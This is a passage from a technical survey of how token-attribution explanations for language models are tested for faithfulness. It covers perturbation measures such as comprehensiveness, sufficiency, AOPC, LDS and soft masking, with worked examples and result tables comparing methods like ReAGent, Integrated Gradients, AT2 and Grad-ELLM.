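Many texts contain more evidence than a model needs. Carton and colleagues removed random words from human rationales and tracked how quickly the two measures fell. In the sentiment and personal-attack datasets, the remaining words were usually still sufficient, which suggests that some of the marked words were redundant. In E-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words depended on each other, so removing some of them had a larger effect.

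The same recall can mean different things depending on whether one piece of evidence is enough or all of it is needed. If either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough to classify a film review as negative, a map that highlights only one has a recall of 0.5 but may describe the model perfectly. If an answer requires two facts, a map with a recall of 0.5 may explain nothing useful.

A benchmark can deal with this by storing each sufficient set separately and comparing the map with the closest one. A map that highlights only "dreadful" then scores 1, as does one that highlights only "awful". If an answer needs two facts, each set contains both, so a map that highlights half of one set and half of another scores only 0.5. Accepting more than one set makes the test easier, even for random maps. In an eight-token text with one labelled pair, two random tokens have an average F1 of 0.25. With two separate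 pairs, the average rises to 0.43, so the random baseline must be scored against the closest set too.

Alternative sets still don't show which evidence the model used. If a passage gives a date twice, a method that highlights the first mention and another that highlights the second both score 1, even if the model copied the date from only one mention.

A generative model may also write something other than the labelled answer. If the reference is "leaves" and the model writes "the leaf", the evidence is the same, so the benchmark can keep the labels and use the model's own words. The target token has to be "leaf", because "the" has different causes. If the model writes "roots", the labels no longer apply. Forcing the model to score "leaves" instead would correctly show what supports that word, but it wouldn't explain the answer the model gave.

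The simplest policy is to exclude wrong answers and report how many there were. A method's score then applies only to the model's correct answers, so a developer investigating errors needs different labels. For the wrong answer "roots", an annotator could mark any text that might have suggested roots, though for many wrong answers there would be no such text.

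## Testing attributions by changing the model's input

If a model wrongly answers "roots" to the photosynthesis question, the labels for "leaves" no longer apply, but a tester can still remove the tokens with the highest attribution scores and measure how far the probability of "roots" falls. This kind of perturbation test requires only the model and its answer. Benchmarks often report such tests alongside label agreement. The main difficulty with these tests is separating the effect of missing evidence from the effect of feeding the model damaged text.

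### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area over the curve

Let p(y | x) be the probability of the target y given the full input x, and let R_k be the k tokens with the highest scores. The two basic measures are

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R_k), \qquad \text{Sufficiency}_k = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R_k)$$

where x∖R_k is the input without those k tokens. A large value is good for comprehensiveness. The sufficiency formula gives a loss, so a small value is good, although some papers subtract it from 1 to make higher values better.

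Both results depend on k. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces this dependence by removing tokens one after another, from the highest score down, and averaging the falls in probability:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus R_k)\big]$$

Suppose two maps agree on the three most important tokens but rank them differently. The target's probability might then fall as follows:

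| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

After three removals, both maps have a comprehensiveness of 0.70 because the remaining text is the same. Map A has a higher AOPC because it ranks the more influential tokens first. Averaging the sufficiency losses in the same way gives a corresponding measure for tokens kept.

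For classification tasks, a tester can count changed answers instead of measuring probabilities. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, remove 5% of the tokens at a time and record how often the predicted class changes. With two classes, this measure does not count a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but it does count a fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

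### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate AT2 with two measures that suit longer outputs. The top-k drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, for a whole generated sequence Y:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid x) - \log p(Y \mid x \setminus R_k)$$

The logarithm matters when the probability is already low. A drop from 0.8 to 0.0001 is only about 0.01 larger than a drop from 0.8 to 0.01, but the log probability falls by 9.0 instead of 4.4.

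The top-k drop tests only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores by removing random sets of sources, which may be tokens or sentences:

1. Draw m random subsets of the sources to keep.
2. For each subset, run the model and record the probability of the original output.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the sources in the subset. This sum is the map's prediction.
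4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities.

In symbols, with v_i equal to 1 if a subset keeps source i and 0 if not, and τ_i the source's attribution score,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(Y \mid x, v^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Take three sentences with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

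| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Second and third | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The map puts the last two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order, so multiplying every attribution score by ten would not change it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the top-5 drop and the LDS on four summarization and question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also attributed a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model's final answers to its preceding reasoning. They sampled 400 examples from each dataset and treated every sentence of a response as a separate target. AT2 consistently beat gradient norms and a plain average of all attention weights, and it roughly matched linear surrogates fitted separately to each example. Those surrogates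 need at least 32 extra model runs per example, while AT2 takes less time than one run.

AT2 had an advantage over the gradient and attention baselines. It learns one coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 training examples, each with 32 random ablations, and chooses the coefficients so that the summed scores correlate with the resulting probabilities. The LDS measures almost the same correlation on new examples, and the gradient methods were not fitted to it. The result shows that attention weights can predict the effects of ablations, which is what AT2 was built to do.

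In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to discard low-scoring passages from HotpotQA questions, which need facts from two of several passages, and the models' answers improved. This shows that the scores are useful for pruning. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a good search engine could also improve answers by discarding irrelevant passages.

### Inputs the model never saw

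Language models are trained on complete text. When a tester deletes half the words of a prompt, the target's probability may fall because the deleted words were evidence for the target or because the remaining text is unlike the training data. The drop helps to evaluate the attribution map only in the first case.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the altered texts are. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences in SST-2, a set of film review sentences. About 1% of unaltered sentences would fail this test. These are the percentages for an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, according to the method that chose the tokens:

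| Change to the chosen tokens | Gradient norms | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Replaced with an unknown-word marker | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Hidden from the attention mechanism | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B, a second model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Deleting tokens selected with KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, damaged the text far more often than deleting tokens selected with gradient norms. The difference must come from which tokens were deleted, and perhaps from how many. A deletion test of the two methods therefore also compares texts with different amounts of damage. AT2's ablations also hide tokens from the attention mechanism, but in longer prompts and other models, where the percentages may differ.

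For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the classification task, the percentage was at most 2.3 for every kind of change. Fine-tuning may have made the model more tolerant of broken text. It may also have changed the likelihoods so much that they no longer separate normal sentences from damaged ones.

### Training the model on incomplete text

One reply is to make incomplete text familiar to the model. Vafa and colleagues start from what a consistent model would do when a word is missing. It would average its predictions over every word that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability:

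$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

Here f is the model's prediction from complete text. Ordinary training does not make a model behave this way when its input is y₁ followed by a gap.

One illustration uses an artificial language in which each string has 17 random binary digits, followed by "=" and whichever digit was more common. A reader who sees only three of the digits, all 1s, should give a final 1 a probability of about 79%, since the 14 hidden digits could still change the majority. The predictions of a small model trained only on complete strings did not reflect this uncertainty. Another model, trained with random digits hidden, gave predictions close to the correct probabilities.

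GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens. Hiding each one with a probability of one half would leave between 464 and 560 of them 99% of the time, so the model would almost never receive a context as short as a typical rationale. Vafa and colleagues instead kept the full text half of the time. Otherwise, they drew a length at random and then picked that many tokens to keep.

Zhao and Shan object that fine-tuning may change how the model reasons, so the test results apply to the fine-tuned model but may not apply to the original. Unchanged accuracy on complete text doesn't rule this out, because two models can make the same predictions from different words.

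Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a second model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training with masks from the start. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that learns to restore masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input. They call this condition validity and add a second, agreement, which requires the attribution scores to predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance. If the scores imply that masking "leaves" will lower the target's logit by 4 and the logit falls by only 1, the scores are wrong by 3, even though the mask is a normal input.

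Madsen and colleagues developed the model themselves and report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Their approach doesn't help in testing a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

Another reply leaves the model alone and fills the gaps with plausible words. ReAGent does this while computing its scores. Starting from random scores for the context tokens, it repeats these steps:

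1. Choose a random 30% of the tokens and replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps.
2. Measure the fall in the target's probability, Δp.
3. Add log((1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)) to the running score of each replaced token and subtract it from the others.
4. Convert the running scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.
5. Replace the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens, and stop if the target is still among the model's three most probable next tokens.

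If the first replacement lowers the probability by 0.5, the replaced tokens gain about 1.1 and the others lose the same amount. If all tokens started with equal scores, each replaced token would then score nine times as high as any other. Later rounds separate the tokens that mattered from those that were replaced with them. Zhao and Shan average three runs to reduce the effect of the random choices.

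ReAGent's replacements make the attribution more natural, but Zhao and Shan still evaluate it by blanking out parts of the input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh put the fluent replacements into the test itself. They train an editor model to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label, then use it as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the second most likely one.
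2. The tester masks the top 10%.
3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the second label.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, the tester masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

A better method should need fewer masked tokens. These are the average percentages for the fine-tuned Gemma model with GPT-J-6B as the editor, on 200 examples per dataset:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB film reviews | AG-News topics |
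|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms (L1) | 32.2 | 32.4 | 44.0 |
| Erasure | 33.4 | 34.4 | 43.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.8 | 36.5 | 42.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.9 | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Random | 44.3 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

On both sets of film reviews, gradient norms and erasure clearly beat random scores. Integrated Gradients is barely better than random, and KernelSHAP is slightly worse. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, which may have worsened its result. On news topics, no method is far from random. Examples that never flip count as 50%, which shrinks the differences between methods on a difficult dataset.

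Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report that the ranking of methods stays consistent across editors but changes considerably when tokens are deleted or masked instead. This supports their case for fluent edits, but an editor can reverse a review by replacing a neutral word with "never". An attribution map can then score well for marking a convenient place to change the text, even if the model barely used the original word. All three datasets are also classification tasks, and free generation has no short list of labels for an editor to target.

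### Soft masking: Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Soft perturbation uses the attribution scores themselves as probabilities. Normalized soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalized soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) began as measures for classifiers, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to generation. For scores s_i between 0 and 1, the tester multiplies the embedding x_i of each token by a random e_i, which is either 0 or 1:

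$$x_i' = e_i x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

The sufficiency test keeps each token with probability equal to its score, s_i, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays in the input in about 90% of the random draws. The comprehensiveness test uses a probability of 1 − s_i instead, which usually removes the important tokens.

Since the probability of a single token is too sensitive a measure, Zhao and Shan compare the model's predictions before and after masking using the Hellinger distance between the probabilities P and P′ over the whole vocabulary of V tokens:

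$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. To set a scale, the tester also blanks every embedding and records the distance H₀ between the original prediction and the prediction from this zero input. If H_keep is the distance after keeping important tokens and H_remove the distance after removing them, then

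$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "true" or "false". With the full prompt, it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the zero input, it gives each 0.5, so the distance between the two predictions, H₀, is 0.227. Keeping the important tokens gives 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.082 from the full-prompt prediction, so Soft-NS is 0.64. Removing them gives 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.447 away, so Soft-NC is 1.97. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because damaged text may move the prediction further than no text.

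Papers differ in what they mask. In Zhao and Shan's formula, e_i is a list of zeros and ones, so a token can lose part of its embedding. Huang and Chan describe one draw per token, so each sample is a text with some tokens blanked out, and the result is soft only because the tester averages over many samples. They acknowledge that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Why a higher average score changes the result

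Soft masking also made some comparisons unfair, as Huang and Chan found. The expected share of tokens that survive the sufficiency test is the average of the attribution scores:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

A method with higher scores therefore keeps more text, whatever its ranking. Take two maps of a four-token input:

| Map | Scores | Expected share kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81, 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 | 32.5% |
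| Second | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | 50% |

If one attribution map's scores are the square roots of another's, both maps rank the tokens identically. The square-root map will usually have the better Soft-NS because the model receives more of the prompt. The comprehensiveness test also removes more text when it uses this map, which tends to raise Soft-NC.

On IMDB reviews with Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for Value Zeroing, which blanks one token at a time inside the model, to 80 for random scores. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than the 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, which kept 18 words. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, with a Soft-NS of 0.138 and 62 words kept.

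Their correction raises every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average matches a target share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For a target of 32.5%, the first map needs α = 1 and the second α = 2. Squaring the second map's scores (0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20) gives the first map's scores exactly, so both maps get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan calculate the corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under each curve.

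The correction can fail on sparse maps. A score of 0 stays 0 when raised to any positive power, so if a method gives 60% of the tokens a score of exactly 0, no positive α can keep more than 40% of the text. A tester should check that every map reaches the target share before comparing the maps.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification and two generation datasets. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. These are the average areas under the curves, with higher values better:

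| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
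| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

No method dominates on sufficiency. Every method beats random scores, but all except ReAGent are within 0.02 of each other on each model. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Mistral is only 0.003.

Grad-ELLM's larger lead on Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about a passage. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 there and random attribution scores reached 1.888, so removing text at random moved the prediction much further than the zero input did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is about 0.55, slightly behind Value Zeroing and attention at about 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model by trying several settings on these same measures, while a fair comparison would choose the setting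 on separate examples.

More worryingly, random scores beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on average comprehensiveness with Llama, and they beat every method on SST-2 with Mistral. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when about half or more of the text remains. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

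These results use dynamic routing, in which the model recalculates its attention for each altered text, so blanking one token can change how the model processes all the others. Huang and Chan also tested fixed routing, which reuses the attention weights from the original text, so blanking a token affects the prediction mostly by removing that token's content. Under fixed routing, Grad-ELLM drops from first to seventh for comprehensiveness on Llama, and Value Zeroing ranks first among the nine methods, one of which assigns random scores.

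Fixed routing stays closer to the original computation, while dynamic routing shows what the model would do with the altered text. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a sentence from a prompt would change the answer needs dynamic routing.

### Redundant evidence, interactions and matching masks

Redundant evidence can give a good map a low score. In the review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", suppose the negative verdict has a probability of 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with only one of them and 0.50 with neither. Removing "dreadful" lowers the probability by only 0.01. If removing a weaker word such as "tired" lowers it by 0.03, a map that ranks "tired" first has the higher comprehensiveness at k = 1. Removing two tokens shows how much the verdict depends on "dreadful" and "awful", but only for maps that rank them as the top two. An erasure map may not rank them there,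 because erasure removes one word at a time and so gives each of them a score of 0.01.

The opposite problem arises when an answer needs two facts together. Removing either one is enough to change the answer, so a map that ranks one fact first and the other last can have perfect comprehensiveness, but its poor sufficiency will reveal the mistake.

Additive scores cannot represent some interactions between words. In a film review, for example, "not" alone and "bad" alone might each make a positive verdict less likely than it is with neither word, while "not bad" makes it more likely. To predict this order by addition, both words would need negative scores with a positive sum, which is impossible. No map can then reach a perfect LDS, so a low result may reflect the limits of additive scores rather than a bad method. Masking words independently causes a related problem because it often splits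 phrases. In one review, Grad-ELLM highlights "very little positive". If each of those words is kept 70% of the time, all three are kept together only 34% of the time. Some of the other samples keep "positive" without the words that reverse its meaning.

A method can also do well because it alters the input in the same way as the test. Huang and Chan say that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, since it directly measures the effect of zeroing tokens. This isn't guaranteed when tokens interact, because Value Zeroing scores them one at a time. When class flips were the measure, it had the best average deletion result on Llama but came second to attention on Mistral.

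ReAGent normally replaces tokens with RoBERTa's predictions. When Zhao and Shan used random vocabulary words instead, the resulting maps had a higher Soft-NC on all six models, although the search took roughly 9 to 35 times as many steps. This suggests a similar mismatch between ReAGent's more natural replacements and Soft-NC, which blanks out embeddings. A tester can check for this by repeating the comparison with a kind of change that none of the methods uses, such as fluent rewriting for methods that delete or mask tokens. If the winner changes, the first result depended on how the test changed the input.

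## Comparing methods across models, tasks and papers

When Zhao and Shan ran the same tests on six models, LIME finished second of eight attribution methods on GPT2-1.5B and last on OPT-6.7B. These are some of their averages over three text-generation datasets for Soft-NC, the soft-masking version of comprehensiveness:

| Method | GPT2-1.5B | GPT-J-6B | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
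| ReAGent | 5.47 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| LIME | 3.47 | 2.09 | −1.43 | −1.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.44 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Attention, all layers | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.17 |

Each number is the logarithm of the ratio of the method's score to the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random and a negative number means worse. A developer who chose LIME for its GPT-2 result would have done better with random attributions on OPT-6.7B. Attention, by contrast, rose from sixth place on GPT2-1.5B to second on OPT-6.7B.

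Some of the difference may come from the test items, because LongRA's filter left between 37 and 149 prompts depending on the model. But rankings can also change between models when the items are the same.

### Each model has its own highest and lowest possible score

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows that the highest and lowest AOPC any ranking can reach depend on the model. For example, suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The weights are the true contributions, so a map that lists them is perfectly faithful to either model. Removing the inputs in order, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the AOPC is the average of these drops, 0.75. The second model's AOPC is 0.90, so its explanation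 looks better, but only because the model relies on fewer inputs.

The way a model combines its inputs matters even more:

| What the model computes | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, added | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, added | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| 0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ and x₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 |

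The worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model. In the "or" model, each input has a substitute, just as "dreadful" and "awful" can stand in for each other in the film review, so removing only one doesn't change the output.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the limits for that model f and input x:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}(f, x)}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}(f, x) - \text{AOPC}_{\min}(f, x)}$$

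On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. If the lowest possible AOPC were 0.05 for both, rescaling each classifier's range to run from 0 to 1 would change an AOPC of 0.25 to 0.80 for RoBERTa and 0.27 for BERT.

The experiments covered twelve classifiers, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means the same order. Sufficiency here means removing the lowest-scored tokens first.

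| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that about 28% of model pairs swapped places, and 0.25 means about 37%. The order of the methods within a model changed much less. For a single input it can't change at all, because the normalization applies the same formula and limits to every method's score. The order can shift only when a benchmark averages over inputs whose limits differ. A benchmark can therefore usually omit the normalization when comparing methods on one model, but needs it to support a claim that one model is easier to explain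 than another.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is impossible beyond about a dozen tokens. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. With five candidates, a 512-token input took about ten minutes on BERT, which has 110 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, as they report, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 12 hours for one such input. The AG-News classifiers needed 1,000 candidates before the limits settled. If the search stops too early, it sets the upper limit too low, so a good attribution map could score above 1.

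Normalization also doesn't solve the problem of damaged text. The removal order that changes the output most may do so partly by producing input unlike the model's training data. All the tests used classifiers, so the size of the effect for generated text is unknown.

Large differences between models can remain after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but haven't tested this.

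*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) reports NAOPC scores for six language models and cites Edin and colleagues for the measure. But it describes NAOPC as the average fall in the model's score over the deletion steps, and doesn't mention the upper and lower limits used in the correction. If the code follows that description, the NAOPC scores can still be used to rank methods within each model, but not to compare results across the six models.

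### Tokenizers and decoding settings

Shilpika and colleagues also noticed that the same word can get different scores because models split it differently. GPT-Neo's tokenizer split "Sentence", the heading at the start of one prompt, into two tokens, and the heading got a lower score than in models that kept it whole. In another comparison, all the models split "Passage" and gave it a low score, while "Question", a single token, got a high one.

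The formula for their method helps explain this. The score of prompt token i compares the probability of the response r given the full prompt p with its probability when token i is hidden:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{\neg i})}, \qquad P(r \mid p_{\neg i}) = \sum_v b_i(v)\, P(r \mid p_{i \to v})$$

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, the second P in the sum uses the prompt with v in position i, and b_i(v) is the probability of v in that position given the rest of the prompt. The sum includes the original token, so A_i cannot exceed −log b_i for that token. If "age" has a 95% chance of filling the gap after "Pass", its score can be at most about 0.05, even if every other token would make the response impossible.

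Adding up the scores of a word's pieces doesn't fix this, because each piece may be easy to guess from the others. Hiding all the pieces of a word together makes comparisons between models fairer. Even then, the method will always give a low score to a word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious, however much the model uses it, so it would be at a disadvantage on a benchmark whose labelled words are predictable.

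Decoding settings, such as temperature, seem to matter less. When Pramanik and colleagues varied them on Llama-3.1-70B, Soft-NC changed by at most 0.6% for HETA and 2.3–3.1% for the nine other methods. For Soft-NS, the figures were 0.8% and 2.6–3.4%. These changes are too small to explain the reversals between models.

The settings should have no effect if the benchmark fixes the text to be explained. Shilpika and colleagues do this by generating a response once, then making the model score exactly those tokens every time. When they use random sampling, they generate 500 responses to each prompt and explain the most frequent one. They also note that a graphics processor can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical text because it may add numbers in a different order. They prevent this by turning on deterministic settings, which is worth doing whenever a ranking depends on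 small differences.

### Concentrated and spread-out evidence

When Zhao and Shan averaged Soft-NC over their six models, ReAGent scored best on all three datasets, but the second-best method varied. It was Integrated Gradients on LongRA, attention on TellMeWhy (questions about why a character in a story did something) and LIME on WikiBio (continuing a biography). Attention was the worst method on LongRA. ReAGent's lead was 3.54 on LongRA, where each example has one clear clue, and 0.08 on WikiBio.

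Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, suggest that the spread of the evidence explains differences like these. Their method, LTP, starts from the direction in the model's output layer that raises the target's score and carries it back through the network to each input token, using the values the model computed on the original text. They compared it with other methods on three datasets:

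- Known 1000 contains short factual sentences to complete.
- SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about a paragraph, and the answer is usually in one place.
- IMDb contains film reviews, in which many words express the sentiment.

They replace token embeddings with zeros and track the probability of the correct next token. "Disruption" is the probability that remains as the highest-scored tokens disappear, and "recovery" is the probability when only those tokens stay. The total is recovery minus disruption, averaged over different numbers of tokens, and higher is better. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B:

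| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, all layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

A plain average of the attention weights does nearly as well as LTP on SQuAD, but gets little more than a third of LTP's total on the IMDb reviews. DePass is far better than random on SQuAD but far worse on IMDb. Its disruption there is close to random (85.5 versus 84.4), but its recovery is much lower (69.7 versus 85.9), which means the model did better with randomly chosen words than with the ones DePass ranked highest.

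The totals can be compared within a column but not across a row. Random removal leaves most of the probability intact on IMDb, so any method has less room to do well there. The attainable limits also probably differ between tasks, as they do between models.

Jantsch and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the three datasets differ in more than how spread out their evidence is. The evaluation could remove any ordinary token in Known 1000, but only tokens in the paragraph or review in the other two. The datasets also differ in text length and type of answer. A more direct test would keep the question and text length the same and vary only the number of sentences that support the answer. If DePass fell behind as that number grew, the result would be good evidence for the explanation.

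Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models. They used Known 1000 when choosing how LTP weights different paths through the network, so LTP's lead on that dataset may be slightly inflated. They say tests on other tasks support the same weighting.

### Settings and stopping rules

A method's scores can depend heavily on its settings. Zhao and Shan tried different settings for ReAGent on LongRA with the smallest GPT-2 model in their study, and the seven Soft-NC scores ranged from 1.48 to 4.01. Their main results use 4.01. If they had used 1.48, ReAGent would have ranked below Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and Gradient SHAP, which all scored about 1.8 or 1.9. Two rows in the table of settings are identical but have scores of 2.17 and 1.48, so either one row contains a misprint or the randomness in ReAGent has a large effect.

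The stopping rule matters on LongRA too, as it did on Lambada. Zhao and Shan repeated Vafa and colleagues' LongRA test but, instead of letting each rationale grow to its own length, gave every method the same number of tokens as the greedy rationale for that prompt:

| Method | Contains the antecedent, own length | Contains the antecedent, greedy length | Avoids the distractor, own length | Avoids the distractor, greedy length |
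|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Attention, all layers | 100% | 94% | 2% | 71% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 99% | 0% | 50% |
| Gradient × embedding | 99% | 47% | 1% | 47% |
| Attention rollout | 100% | 36% | 12% | 93% |

The stopping rule probably explains most of the change, although the two studies also used different GPT-2 models. With the shorter rationales, attention rollout avoids the distractor better than greedy rationalization does, but it misses the antecedent in almost two thirds of the prompts.

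Rollout must therefore often have chosen tokens that belong to neither. A bias towards the beginning or end of a text would produce this pattern, because the digression in LongRA is in the middle. A tester can check for this bias by placing the evidence equally often in every part of the text and averaging each method's scores by position. If the average still peaks at the first or last tokens, the method gives those positions high scores regardless of the evidence. Averaging by word instead would show whether a method favours particular words or punctuation marks.

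### The same methods in the HETA and ReAGent papers

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA with the faithfulness measures that Zhao and Shan had adapted, on the same three datasets. Both papers include GPT-J, so their results for methods that appear in both should be similar. For Soft-NC on LongRA, they are not:

| Method | HETA paper, GPT-J | ReAGent paper, GPT-J | ReAGent paper, average of six models |
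|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | – | – |
| Hidden-state matching ("Peering") | 2.05 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 4.89 | 1.87 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 5.48 | 5.40 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

By Soft-NC, ReAGent consistently ranks second for Llama-3.1-70B, but for GPT-J it ranks fourth on LongRA, sixth on TellMeWhy and fifth on WikiBio. Pramanik and colleagues state in the text that it consistently ranks second.

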